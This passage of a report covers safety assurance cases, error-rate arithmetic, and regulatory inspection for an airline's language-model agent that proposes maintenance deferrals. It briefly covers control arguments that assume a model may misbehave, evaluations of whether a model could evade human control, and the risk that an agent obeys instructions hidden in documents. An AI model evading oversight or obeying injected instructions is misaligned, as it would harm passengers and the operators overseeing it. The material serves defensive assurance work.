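The companion method applies to the whole system around the component. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, split the top claim in two. The system must be sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and remain so outside it. For the airline, these correspond to the operating envelope and the fallback. Under SACE, engineers should also look for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards, at every level of the design. SACE covers only the work done before a system enters service and does not explicitly deal with groups of cooperating agents.

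AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute have been working on safety cases for general-purpose models since 2024. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this work "upstream" because it assesses the model itself, for example whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. "Downstream" safety concerns a system in its context of use. Even a good upstream case from a supplier provides almost no evidence about whether the model confuses neighbouring entries in an MEL.

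Some upstream arguments are still worth borrowing. In a control argument, the operator assumes that the model may misbehave and tries to show that the safeguards around it would contain the damage. This suits an operator well because most of the evidence concerns software and people that the operator can examine. An inability argument, the claim that the model is not capable of the harm, is useless here because an agent that can write a correct deferral can also write a wrong one.

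| Part of the method | Use for the airline's agent |
|---|---|
| AMLAS scoping and requirements | Usable, because "no repair date later than the MEL limit" says nothing about how the model works |
| AMLAS data management and model learning | Not usable without the supplier's records |
| AMLAS verification and deployment | Usable with the airline's own tests, repeated for each model version |
| SACE operating context and hazards | Usable, with the operating envelope and the hazard analysis |
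| SACE operation outside the context | Usable, with the fallback and the rehearsed stop |
| Inability arguments | Not usable |
| Control arguments | Usable for the checker, the review and the stop |

Habli and colleagues' BIG argument places an assurance case for the whole system above a case for each model, whether purpose-built or general-purpose. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) extend the argument to closed-source general-purpose models, and concede that the way such models are developed can be too complex for established methods.

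More testing can only partly replace the missing records. Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA, explains why. A few tests of a metal bracket are convincing because physical behaviour is continuous, so engineers can infer what happens between the loads they tried. They cannot infer how a learned component will behave between the inputs they tested. The airline's case should therefore rely as much as it can on the checker, whose code its engineers can read.

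The assurance case should rely very little on explanations of the model's choices. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* sketches an assurance case for a hypothetical trial in London's airspace. The agent's neural network has about 8,320 parameters, and its developers built the network, hold its parameters and have frozen them. The paper still treats explaining the agent's recommendations as an unsolved problem. A rented language model is far larger, and the airline cannot inspect its internals.

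### The airline's case

The top claim is that using the agent does not raise the risk of dispatching an unairworthy aircraft above its level under the present process. The terms of this claim need to be defined before anyone argues for it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a top claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, the authority and the criteria for acceptable risk. Here "the agent" means one numbered configuration that has two functions and acts only after approval. "Unairworthy" means that the aircraft departs with a defect, or a combination of defects, that its MEL forbids for that flight. "The present process" means controllers planning by hand for the same fleet.

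| Supporting claim | Evidence it needs | One defeater |
|---|---|---|
| In the present process, about 20 inadmissible deferrals take effect a year | An audit of manual decisions by people who did not make them | The auditors trust the same faulty records that misled the controllers |
| At most 1 percent of the agent's proposals are inadmissible | Replay, simulation and shadow operation with this configuration | Winter brings kinds of defect that the tests did not contain |
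| The checker stops 95 percent of inadmissible proposals | Injected faults, with the checker off and then on | The engineers who wrote the rules also chose the faults |
| Controllers catch 80 percent of those the checker misses | Planted errors that have already passed the real checker | The planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| When the agent is stopped or outside its envelope, controllers plan as safely as they do now | Rehearsals without the agent, and staffing records | Too few controllers are on duty, or they are out of practice |

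The claims about the agent, the checker and the controllers together give the number of inadmissible deferrals that take effect while the agent is in use. If that number is no higher than under manual planning, and the pilots' checks work equally well in both cases, the agent has not raised the risk. The condition about pilots needs its own support, because a hurried controller's mistake may look odd to a pilot, while the agent's mistakes have the same neat, standard wording as everything else it writes.

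This top claim does not cover permitted defects that build up, so the airline also needs a claim that the number of open defects per aircraft does not rise, with the average time to repair as evidence.

It helps to write the case before the results are in. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The decision at that point was whether to fund more work, so its claim is only that the company could make a case for the agent being safe to deploy once the controls were in place and the evidence had met its objectives. The airline could write the same kind of case before shadow operation begins, so that its promises are on file when the results arrive.

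### A baseline to compare with

The comparison depends on knowing how often controllers get deferrals wrong. Asking them won't help much, because nobody remembers the errors that nobody noticed.

Habli and colleagues give an example of a requirement with a measured baseline. A satellite that detects wildfires must raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. The satellite must also identify 95 percent of the active fires that its instrument captures, which is an absolute target.

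Suppose the airline audits 18,000 manual decisions, about 90 days' worth, and finds five inadmissible deferrals that took effect, or about 20 a year. Because five is a small count, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 7 to 47 a year. At three minutes a decision, the audit takes 900 hours, although software can recheck the dates and categories.

The auditors should later judge the agent's decisions by the same method. An agent leaves a complete log, so its mistakes are easier to find than a controller's, and a careless comparison would count that against the agent. A comparison can also be unfair to controllers if it ignores the problems they quietly fix. Neogi asks what the human currently contributes to safety in the function that AI would replace. At the airline, a controller might phone a mechanic about a vague note and so avoid a bad deferral. An audit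 of final decisions includes this contribution, which a list of typical human errors would miss.

If the old records are too poor to audit, the best substitute is to build the baseline during shadow operation, when independent reviewers can judge the controller's decision and the agent's on the same defect in the same weather. Building a baseline is harder for an airline that already uses the agent. If ten controllers each work one shift a month without it and make 70 decisions per shift, collecting 18,000 decisions takes more than two years.

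An airline without a baseline has to drop the comparison. It can instead claim an absolute limit, such as ten inadmissible deferrals taking effect a year, and justify it from standards and the judgement of engineers and pilots, both of which AMLAS accepts as sources of risk criteria. Another airline's error rate would not be a suitable basis, because its fleet, MEL and staff are different. An absolute limit may be wise even with a baseline, because matching the old process may not be enough. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues caution that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from its conventional equivalent.

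### Combining the safeguards

Assume that 1 percent of the agent's proposals are inadmissible, which is ten times the rate of one in a thousand used so far. The number that take effect in a year is

73,000 × p × (1 − c) × (1 − r)

where p is the share of proposals that are inadmissible, c is the share of those that the checker stops, and r is the share of the remainder that controllers catch. With p at 1 percent there are 730 inadmissible proposals a year. A checker that stops 95 percent leaves about 37, and controllers who catch 80 percent of those leave about 7. Against a baseline of 20, the top claim looks comfortable.

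It is easy to get r wrong because it is the rate at which controllers catch errors that have already got past the checker, and those are not a random sample of all errors. If controllers catch only 30 percent of them, about 26 a year take effect and the top claim fails, even though the agent and the checker have not changed.

This can happen without any change in the controllers' skill. In the earlier example with planted errors, controllers caught 91 percent of proposals with a neighbouring MEL entry and 24 percent of those that relied on a lamp recorded against the wrong aircraft. A test with five wrong entries for every lamp error would give an overall catch rate of about 80 percent. If the airline then improved the checker so that it stopped most wrong entries, the remaining errors might include ten lamp errors for every wrong entry. The same controllers would catch about 30 percent of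 those errors.

Multiplying the catch rates of two safeguards, each measured on errors in general, is therefore correct only if they fail independently. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common-cause failure. The airline has to show independence by:

- planting only errors that the real checker has passed, in roughly the mix that shadow operation revealed
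- tracing where the agent, the checker and the controller each get their data, and marking every source they share.

If the only evidence is that the checker stops 95 percent of errors overall and controllers catch 80 percent overall, the cautious course is to credit only the checker, the stronger safeguard. That leaves 37 errors a year, nearly twice the baseline.

Even good evidence leaves some uncertainty. If the tests support catch rates of only 93 percent for the checker and 70 percent for the controllers, about 15 errors a year take effect. That is below the estimated baseline of 20, but the audit could not rule out a true baseline of 7. The airline could therefore claim only that the agent is probably no worse than manual planning. A stronger claim would need a larger audit or a wider margin. Errors in proposals that nobody reviews also count as missed. If a risk-based review covers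 90 percent of the errors that pass the checker and controllers catch 80 percent of those, r is only 72 percent and about 10 errors a year take effect.

### Keeping the case current

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product, fairly stable evidence and managed changes. An agent can undermine all three. The paper recommends that an agent's assurance case track the authority delegated to the agent, changes in assumptions, remaining unknowns and the events that would invalidate the argument.

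York's guidance leaves much of this to the operator. SACE excludes the operational phase, and AMLAS asks for a claim that the component stays safe in operation but refers readers elsewhere for the details. To do this, the airline can tie each assumption to something it already measures and give the assumption an expiry condition.

| Assumption | Monitored measure | Expires when |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the one the airline tested | Configuration number on each proposal | The number changes, or the supplier retires the version |
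| New defects resemble the test cases | Share of defects of a kind not in the tests | The share exceeds 5 percent in a month, or a new aircraft type arrives |
| The flight programme the checker reads is current | Weekly comparison with the flights actually made | Any copy carries a false time |
| Controllers catch 80 percent of errors that pass the checker | Planted errors | The rate falls below 70 percent in a quarter, or three months pass without a test |
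| The manual baseline still applies | Decisions made on shifts without the agent | Two years pass, or the fleet or MEL changes substantially |

The thresholds are judgements. Conditions based on time matter as much as those based on results, because a measurement that nobody has repeated for a year no longer supports any claim. When an assumption expires, every claim that rests on it loses its support, and the agent should be limited to giving advice until someone renews the evidence.

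The case also shows what has to be renewed when the supplier replaces the model. The claim about inadmissible proposals expires. The claims about the checker and the controllers expire too, even though nobody has changed the checker or retrained the controllers, because a new model makes different mistakes and the mix of errors that each safeguard faces may have changed. The manual baseline and the rehearsals of the fallback remain valid.

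Neogi warns of another slow change, "criticality creep". An agent that began by deferring repairs to lamps and seat belts may be deferring repairs to flight controls two years later, after a series of additions that each seemed small. The case should name the kinds of equipment it covers, so that any new kind is clearly outside it.

### The charge of bias and paperwork

Critics say that assurance cases encourage the complacency they are supposed to prevent. A team whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. At the airline, the team could make a misleading case using only true numbers, for example by testing controllers on a mix with five wrong MEL entries for every lamp error and reporting the resulting catch rate of 80 percent.

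The other complaint is that people produce the case only because someone requires it. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and cite a 2008 complaint about "shelf-ware", meaning cases that sit unread. In the best-known example, reported by Habli and colleagues, the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted the danger of safety cases turning into a bureaucratic exercise. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but they accept that robust evidence of effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopt the method because it looks sensible. One accident does not show that safety cases do harm on average, but their defenders also lack a good comparison showing that they help.

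The dispute has carried over to AI. Feakins and colleagues describe an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development, and that much of the AI work has skipped this and argued for safety only at the end. They also reject Bowen and colleagues' suggestion that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case, because in defence the evaluation continues until the equipment is retired. These replies are right about how people should use safety cases, but they offer less reassurance about actual practice, since the complaint about shelf-ware came from within the profession.

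Independent challenge is a more practical answer. The airline could give someone outside the project access to the raw data and have them write down defeaters before reading the team's answers. Unresolved defeaters would stay in the case under the challenger's name, where managers and inspectors can see them. Language models may help find defeaters, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) cites earlier work that used them for this. The airline should choose a different model from the agent's, and it should not rely on any model to find defeaters that arise from local working practices, such as night mechanics borrowing lamps from parked aircraft.

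A stronger version would have the challenger write a full "risk case" arguing that the agent is unsafe. In an influential 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues proposed reviewing such cases alongside safety cases for AI. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have examined and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of the format meant it to replace safety cases. That history is a reason to be cautious about the format, but it does not weaken the argument for paying somebody to look for the 30 percent.

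The airline can test the challenger much as it tests its controllers. It could give her a copy of the case with a few deliberate flaws, such as a catch rate measured on the wrong mix of errors or an audit that covers only the summer. If she finds none of them, her approval of the real case is very weak evidence that the case is sound.

Habli and colleagues expect more detailed paperwork where a system is more critical, novel or uncertain, which implies that a page is enough for a tool that books early lamp replacements. The airline could go through the case for deferrals line by line, ask what result would make it stop the agent, and delete the lines for which nobody has an answer.

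## How regulators can inspect an operator's use of agents

The assurance case sets out what the airline believes about its agent. To check those beliefs, inspectors have to open the logs, try the controls and watch people work. Two inspectors could do this in about four days. If they have less time, they should keep the log samples and the stop test and shorten the rest.

### A four-day visit

The airline's inventory of AI tools will list only those that somebody thought to declare, so it is safer to begin with access rights. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German article on agents in grid operation, argues that "agent" is a vague word, while whether a system has the right to write data, and not just read it, is a clear fact. At the airline, 31 accounts might have permission to write to the maintenance system. Of these, 27 belong to people and one each to the parts store,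 the flight programme and the declared agent. Nobody present can explain the last account, which may turn out to belong to a supplier's trial from the spring that is still running.

Inspectors will find more uses of agents by checking invoices from model suppliers, network traffic to those suppliers, and the release notes of software the airline already owns, because an update can add an agent to an old product. These records would not show a planner pasting defect reports into a chatbot on his own phone, so inspectors should ask the night shift about that directly.

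Next come the decisions. Inspectors, not the airline, should pick 60 proposals at random from the past year's log. If 5 percent of the records are incomplete, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

A random sample of 60 proposals has only a 6 percent chance of including an error that affects one proposal in a thousand. The sample therefore tests the airline's record-keeping but provides little information about the agent's error rate. To look for errors, inspectors should add 60 higher-risk proposals, such as those with flight restrictions, from snowy evenings or from the first week after an update. Reviewing all 120 proposals takes 20 hours at ten minutes each.

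The agent's log may be missing some decisions, and inspectors can't detect this by sampling the log. They should also pick 20 defects from the aircraft's technical logs and look for the agent's record of each.

Many operators might fail at this stage. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. That is one person's opinion, but CISA also accepts that a robust audit trail may be difficult to produce even where regulations require one.

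Inspectors can then replay some of the decisions. The envelope checker is ordinary software, so if they feed it a recorded proposal with the data and rules of that day, it must return the verdict in the log. A different verdict means that the airline's records are incomplete or somebody has altered them. The model is less predictable, so inspectors could run it ten times on the saved text of each of 20 risky cases, using a test system with no connection to the real one, and look for any inadmissible proposal. Ten runs have a 65 percent chance of catching an error that occurs one time in ten, so a clean result is only modest evidence that the model doesn't make such errors. If the supplier has retired the version, inspectors can't rerun it and have only the saved records to examine.

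The inspectors should also submit bad proposals of their own to the checker on the test system: a deferral without its night ban, a repair date one day late, a sixth open defect on one aircraft, and a midnight flight programme with a false time stamp. The airline's rules should block the first three. They will probably let the false time stamp through, and it is more reassuring if the safety manager already knows this.

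The inspectors choose when to run the stop test. They ask the controller on duty to stop the agent without help from the manager who wrote the procedure, then check whether queued jobs ended. They can use the log to check whether the stop rules also work between visits. For example, the airline's rule restricts the agent to advice after 20 rejections in a day. If there were four such days last year and the agent kept filling in deferrals on one of them, someone has to explain who allowed it.

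Inspectors should interview controllers without a manager present. They should ask "When did you last reject a proposal, and what happened afterwards?" rather than "Do you check the proposals?", because everyone will answer yes to the second question. An inspector can also sit beside a controller while she reviews live proposals and note which documents she opens. People are more careful when someone is watching, so the inspector should compare these with the documents the controller opened the week before.

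Finally, the inspectors trace one model update. They should choose it from the configuration numbers in the log, because the airline's change register omits any change that nobody registered. If the log shows 14 configurations in a year and the register shows 12 approvals, two changes went live without approval. For the chosen update, the supplier's notice should have the earliest date, followed by the assessment, the tests, the approval and the first live proposal. Inspectors should also ask which claims in the assurance case the airline renewed.

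### Findings that should restrict the agent

| Finding | Restriction |
|---|---|
| An undeclared agent can write to the maintenance system | Revoke its access until the airline has assessed it |
| The airline cannot reconstruct more than 3 of the 60 random decisions | Advice only, until a new sample passes |
| A model version went live without an assessment | Return to the approved version, or stop |
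| Queued or delegated work continues after a stop | Advice only, until a repeat test succeeds |
| Controllers rarely catch an error that the assurance case relies on them to catch | No deferrals of the kind affected |
| Too few people can plan by hand | Fewer aircraft under the agent |

The limit of three decisions is a matter of judgement. Most of the restrictions stop only some of the agent's activities, which makes it easier for an inspector to impose them early.

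A single inadmissible deferral is not enough to be listed in the table, because under the airline's own case about seven a year would take effect even on favourable assumptions. If staff found the error, rechecked similar deferrals and reported it, the safety management system worked as intended, and a regulator who punishes them will hear about fewer errors next year. The deferral is a serious finding if inspectors discover it before the airline does.

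### What regulators can do now

An inspector's power to impose any of this depends on the sector. Most regulators' powers apply to the operator, its licence or its procedures, and cover planning software only indirectly.

| Regulator | What it controls | How that reaches an agent |
|---|---|---|
| ONR, UK nuclear | Site licences, and the licensee's procedures for modifications | As a modification to the plant or its procedures |
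| NRC, US nuclear | Plant licences, and changes that need a licence amendment | As a change the plant must screen first |
| CAA, UK aviation | The airline's approvals, including its minimum equipment list (MEL) and every change to it | Through the airline's management of change |
| ORR, British rail | The railway's safety management, by inspection | Through the railway's own test of significance |
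| NERC, North American grid | Mandatory reliability standards | When the agent affects the grid or can reach its control systems |

These powers cover general-purpose agents only because the agents change how a regulated organisation works. None of the powers provides for routine approval of office software.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has been preparing for AI since at least 2020, according to NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned. That year Adelard, now part of NCC Group, examined where AI might disrupt existing nuclear regulation. In 2023 ONR and an industry body funded a regulatory sandbox, for which Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases. ONR published its strategic approach in April 2024. In September 2024 it issued a paper with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)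 and their Canadian counterpart on what to consider when developing AI for nuclear use. The NRC also has a strategic plan for AI. These papers provide guidance but do not approve any tools.

NCC Group's March 2026 report is advice to ONR, not ONR policy. In it, NCC Group mentions using language models to summarise plant data and write safety cases, and expects bought-in products to contain more and more code written by language models. It recommends that assessors examine the whole arrangement of people, software and plant before they concentrate on the AI component. It also assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service, because showing that every later change in behaviour is safe would probably be infeasible. An agent with a memory only partly meets this assumption, because stored information can change its behaviour even when the model is fixed.

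The power grid's rules have more force because the standards administered by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces them. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), an article by a law firm, treats as an open question whether a violation caused by an AI-driven decision brings the same legal exposure as one caused by a person. The exposure should be the same, because the standards bind the company and the company chooses its tools. The article also points out that NERC's security standards require change management for any system with access to important grid equipment, which is difficult when the model changes often.

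State utility commissions have recently begun to ask about utilities' use of AI. In August 2026, Mondaq reported that no state commission had specifically addressed operational AI at utilities, although Arizona had opened an inquiry. On 17 September, New York's commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI every six months, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Utilities will be describing their own use of AI, so somebody still has to check whether the reports are complete, although Walton (2026) calls the requirement an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

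The wording of such questions matters. Arizona asked about forecasting, procurement and planning, so a utility could answer truthfully without mentioning an agent that dispatches repair crews. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that in October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a broader review of AI that helps manage electric, gas and water systems. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) adds that they want details of each system, its human oversight, outside vendors and maintenance technology in power plants.

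### Should language models make safety decisions at all?

In December 2025, CISA and its partners advised that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and partners including CISA issued guidance that recommends using agents for low-risk tasks. Both documents are advice from cyber-security bodies that do not license airlines or power stations. The May guidance is about agents in IT environments.

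There are good reasons to ban agents from having write access. Nobody can yet rule out that a model will obey an instruction hidden in a document, and testing cannot show that rare errors are rare enough. A ban is also easy to inspect, because the inspector only has to check whether any agent's account has write access and doesn't have to judge how often controllers catch errors.

Others want to match the restriction to the consequences. *Welcome to COGNITO*, Idaho National Laboratory's self-assessment guide for grid operators, has them select uses of AI by consequence and the maturity of the technology. *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*, an opinion article in T&D World, proposes letting AI prepare switching plans and crew dispatch for a person to approve. Under its proposal, AI could act by itself only in pre-approved scenarios for restoring power after a fault, and could never have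 full autonomy on the main transmission system. NCC Group notes that many AI uses proposed for nuclear plants are in design and maintenance, where verifying the output may be more feasible.

Their best argument is that the people who do this work now also make mistakes. Based on the figures in the airline's assurance case, a ban would add about 13 bad deferrals a year if controllers catch 80 percent of the errors that pass the checker. If they catch only 30 percent, the ban would prevent about 6. Because a ban could increase or reduce bad deferrals, only an operator that has measured its error rate with and without the agent can justifiably use this argument. An operator that has never audited its human planners should follow the agencies' advice.

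### Where scheduling becomes a safety decision

This assumes that someone can tell a safety decision from a scheduling decision. CISA's guidance might help, since it always uses "safety" to mean functional safety in operational technology. Read narrowly, that definition covers automatic protection, such as a trip that closes a valve, but not maintenance scheduling, so language models could be used for the latter.

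The earlier example of the yearly trip test shows that the narrow reading is wrong. Skipping one test lowered the trip's safety integrity level by one, so the scheduling decision was also a functional safety decision.

Sorting agents by department works no better. Haufe describes a German pilot project in grid planning whose agent writes to the planning data, and a control-room agent from the Fraunhofer research institute that only reads. Planning sounds safer than the control room, but its agent has more power. Write access is also an incomplete test. An agent that reserves a hangar slot has write access but can do little harm. A read-only agent that wrongly clears an outage request can lead an operator to black out a region.

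It is better to ask whether a proposal, if wrong, would remove, weaken or postpone something that a safety analysis relies on. Skipping the trip test would, as would deferring a landing light on an aircraft with an evening flight, but replacing a cabin reading lamp early would not. At the airline, perhaps 40 of the 200 daily proposals need the stricter treatment, and engineers can identify most of them from a list of equipment. The list must also include the limit on accumulated defects.

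The word "make" is also open to interpretation. If a controller approves the deferral, the airline can say that she made the decision and the model only advised. The planted errors offer a way to check that claim. In the earlier example, controllers caught most proposals that used a neighbouring MEL entry, so they do decide those cases. They missed most of those that relied on a lamp recorded against the wrong aircraft, so the model is making those decisions, whoever signs for them. A regulator applying the agencies' advice could reasonably start with decisions where controllers miss most of the errors.

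### Proposals for closing the gaps

The costs below are rough estimates for the example airline, apart from supplier disclosure.

| Proposal | Cost | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Report inadmissible deferrals that take effect | 28 hours a year | Errors that nobody notices |
| Supplier disclosure | One document for all customers, plus updates | The supplier does not know what a landing light is for |
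| Independent assessor | 225 hours per model version | Few qualified people, paid by the operator |
| Supervised trial | 13 inspector days over three months | Says little about the next version |
| A second, different model | Roughly twice the testing and assessment | Both models may share an error |

**Incident reporting** takes little time if the threshold is sensible. Seven reports a year at four hours each take 28 hours. If the airline had to report all 730 inadmissible proposals in its assurance case, including those that the checker blocked, it would need 2,920 hours, well over one full-time job. Reports are most useful when pooled across companies. If 30 airlines use the same model and each sees the same misreading every two years, each will probably treat it as a slip, but a shared register would receive 15 reports a year. Half-yearly returns like New York's are too slow for this,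 since a fault could run for months before anyone outside the company heard of it. Regulators can also reward companies for being open about their failures. According to Mondaq, NERC's penalty guidelines take into account whether a company reported its own violation.

It would help if suppliers disclosed version changes and known failure modes. T&D World also recommends a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and keeping each component at a fixed version. An operator can use the list to find a component with a security hole, but not to predict how the model will read a pilot's note.

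One independent assessor would need about 225 hours to complete the airline's six-week review. A shared method would spare each operator from inventing its own. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, is developing one called SAFERai.power to evaluate AI before utilities deploy it.

The most detailed proposal is AAIGF-E, a governance framework for AI on the main transmission grid. It has 111 controls in 11 domains, according to *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, the website of one of its authors. If evidence for each control takes four hours to collect, collecting it all once takes 444 hours, or about a quarter of a person's working year. A large utility could spare that time, but a small one would find it difficult. The standards the framework is mapped to, including NERC's security rules, cover cyber-security and AI management, but none is a functional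 safety standard. A utility could therefore satisfy most of the controls and still have an agent that postpones the wrong test. An inspector could use the framework to find missing controls, but would still have to check a sample of the agent's decisions.

A supervised trial lets the regulator learn alongside the operator, and it needs only one inspector for a day a week over three months. However, the operators who volunteer will tend to be the more careful ones. ONR's sandbox also used example cases, so it could test safety arguments but not how tired controllers behave in real operations.

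Dependence on a few models is the hardest problem to leave to individual operators, because each may be choosing the best product available. Pendleton and colleagues, in the Carnegie study, compare AI with the utilities' gradual move onto the internet in the 1990s, which left them struggling with cyber threats ever since. They want safeguards in place now, before models are so embedded that reversing course is prohibitively expensive. They also note that AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications. An agent that schedules a grid operator's repair crews may be unavailable during the blackout those crews are needed to fix, so an inspector should ask whether the fallback works when the data centre and the telephone network are down too.

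Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with CISA leading on its cyber-security. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), this would open up federal resources, though choosing a lead agency could be bureaucratically difficult. Better security would make an attack on a supplier less likely, but it would not prevent a model from misreading the same minimum equipment list (MEL) entry at 30 airlines, or a supplier from retiring a version that all 30 depend on.

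A regulator could cap the share of operators that use one model, but the last few airlines would then have to buy their second choice, which may be less safe. It would be much less burdensome to stagger updates so that 30 airlines do not switch versions in the same week, and to require each airline to show that it can operate for 15 days without its supplier.

Meeting that requirement takes people, and RAND's commentary *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes a reserve of trained workers, with funded training places, regular recertification and drills. It cites the early COVID-19 pandemic, when American states had to call programmers out of retirement because few others still knew COBOL, the old language behind their unemployment benefits systems. RAND accepts that such a reserve is inefficient until it is needed, but argues that governments have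 to organise it because markets tend to cut spare capacity. At an airline, a controller from another company would not know the fleet, its MEL or which mechanic to phone. A shared reserve could take over routine planning after some preparation, but each airline would still need a few people of its own who handle difficult cases by hand often enough to stay good at them.
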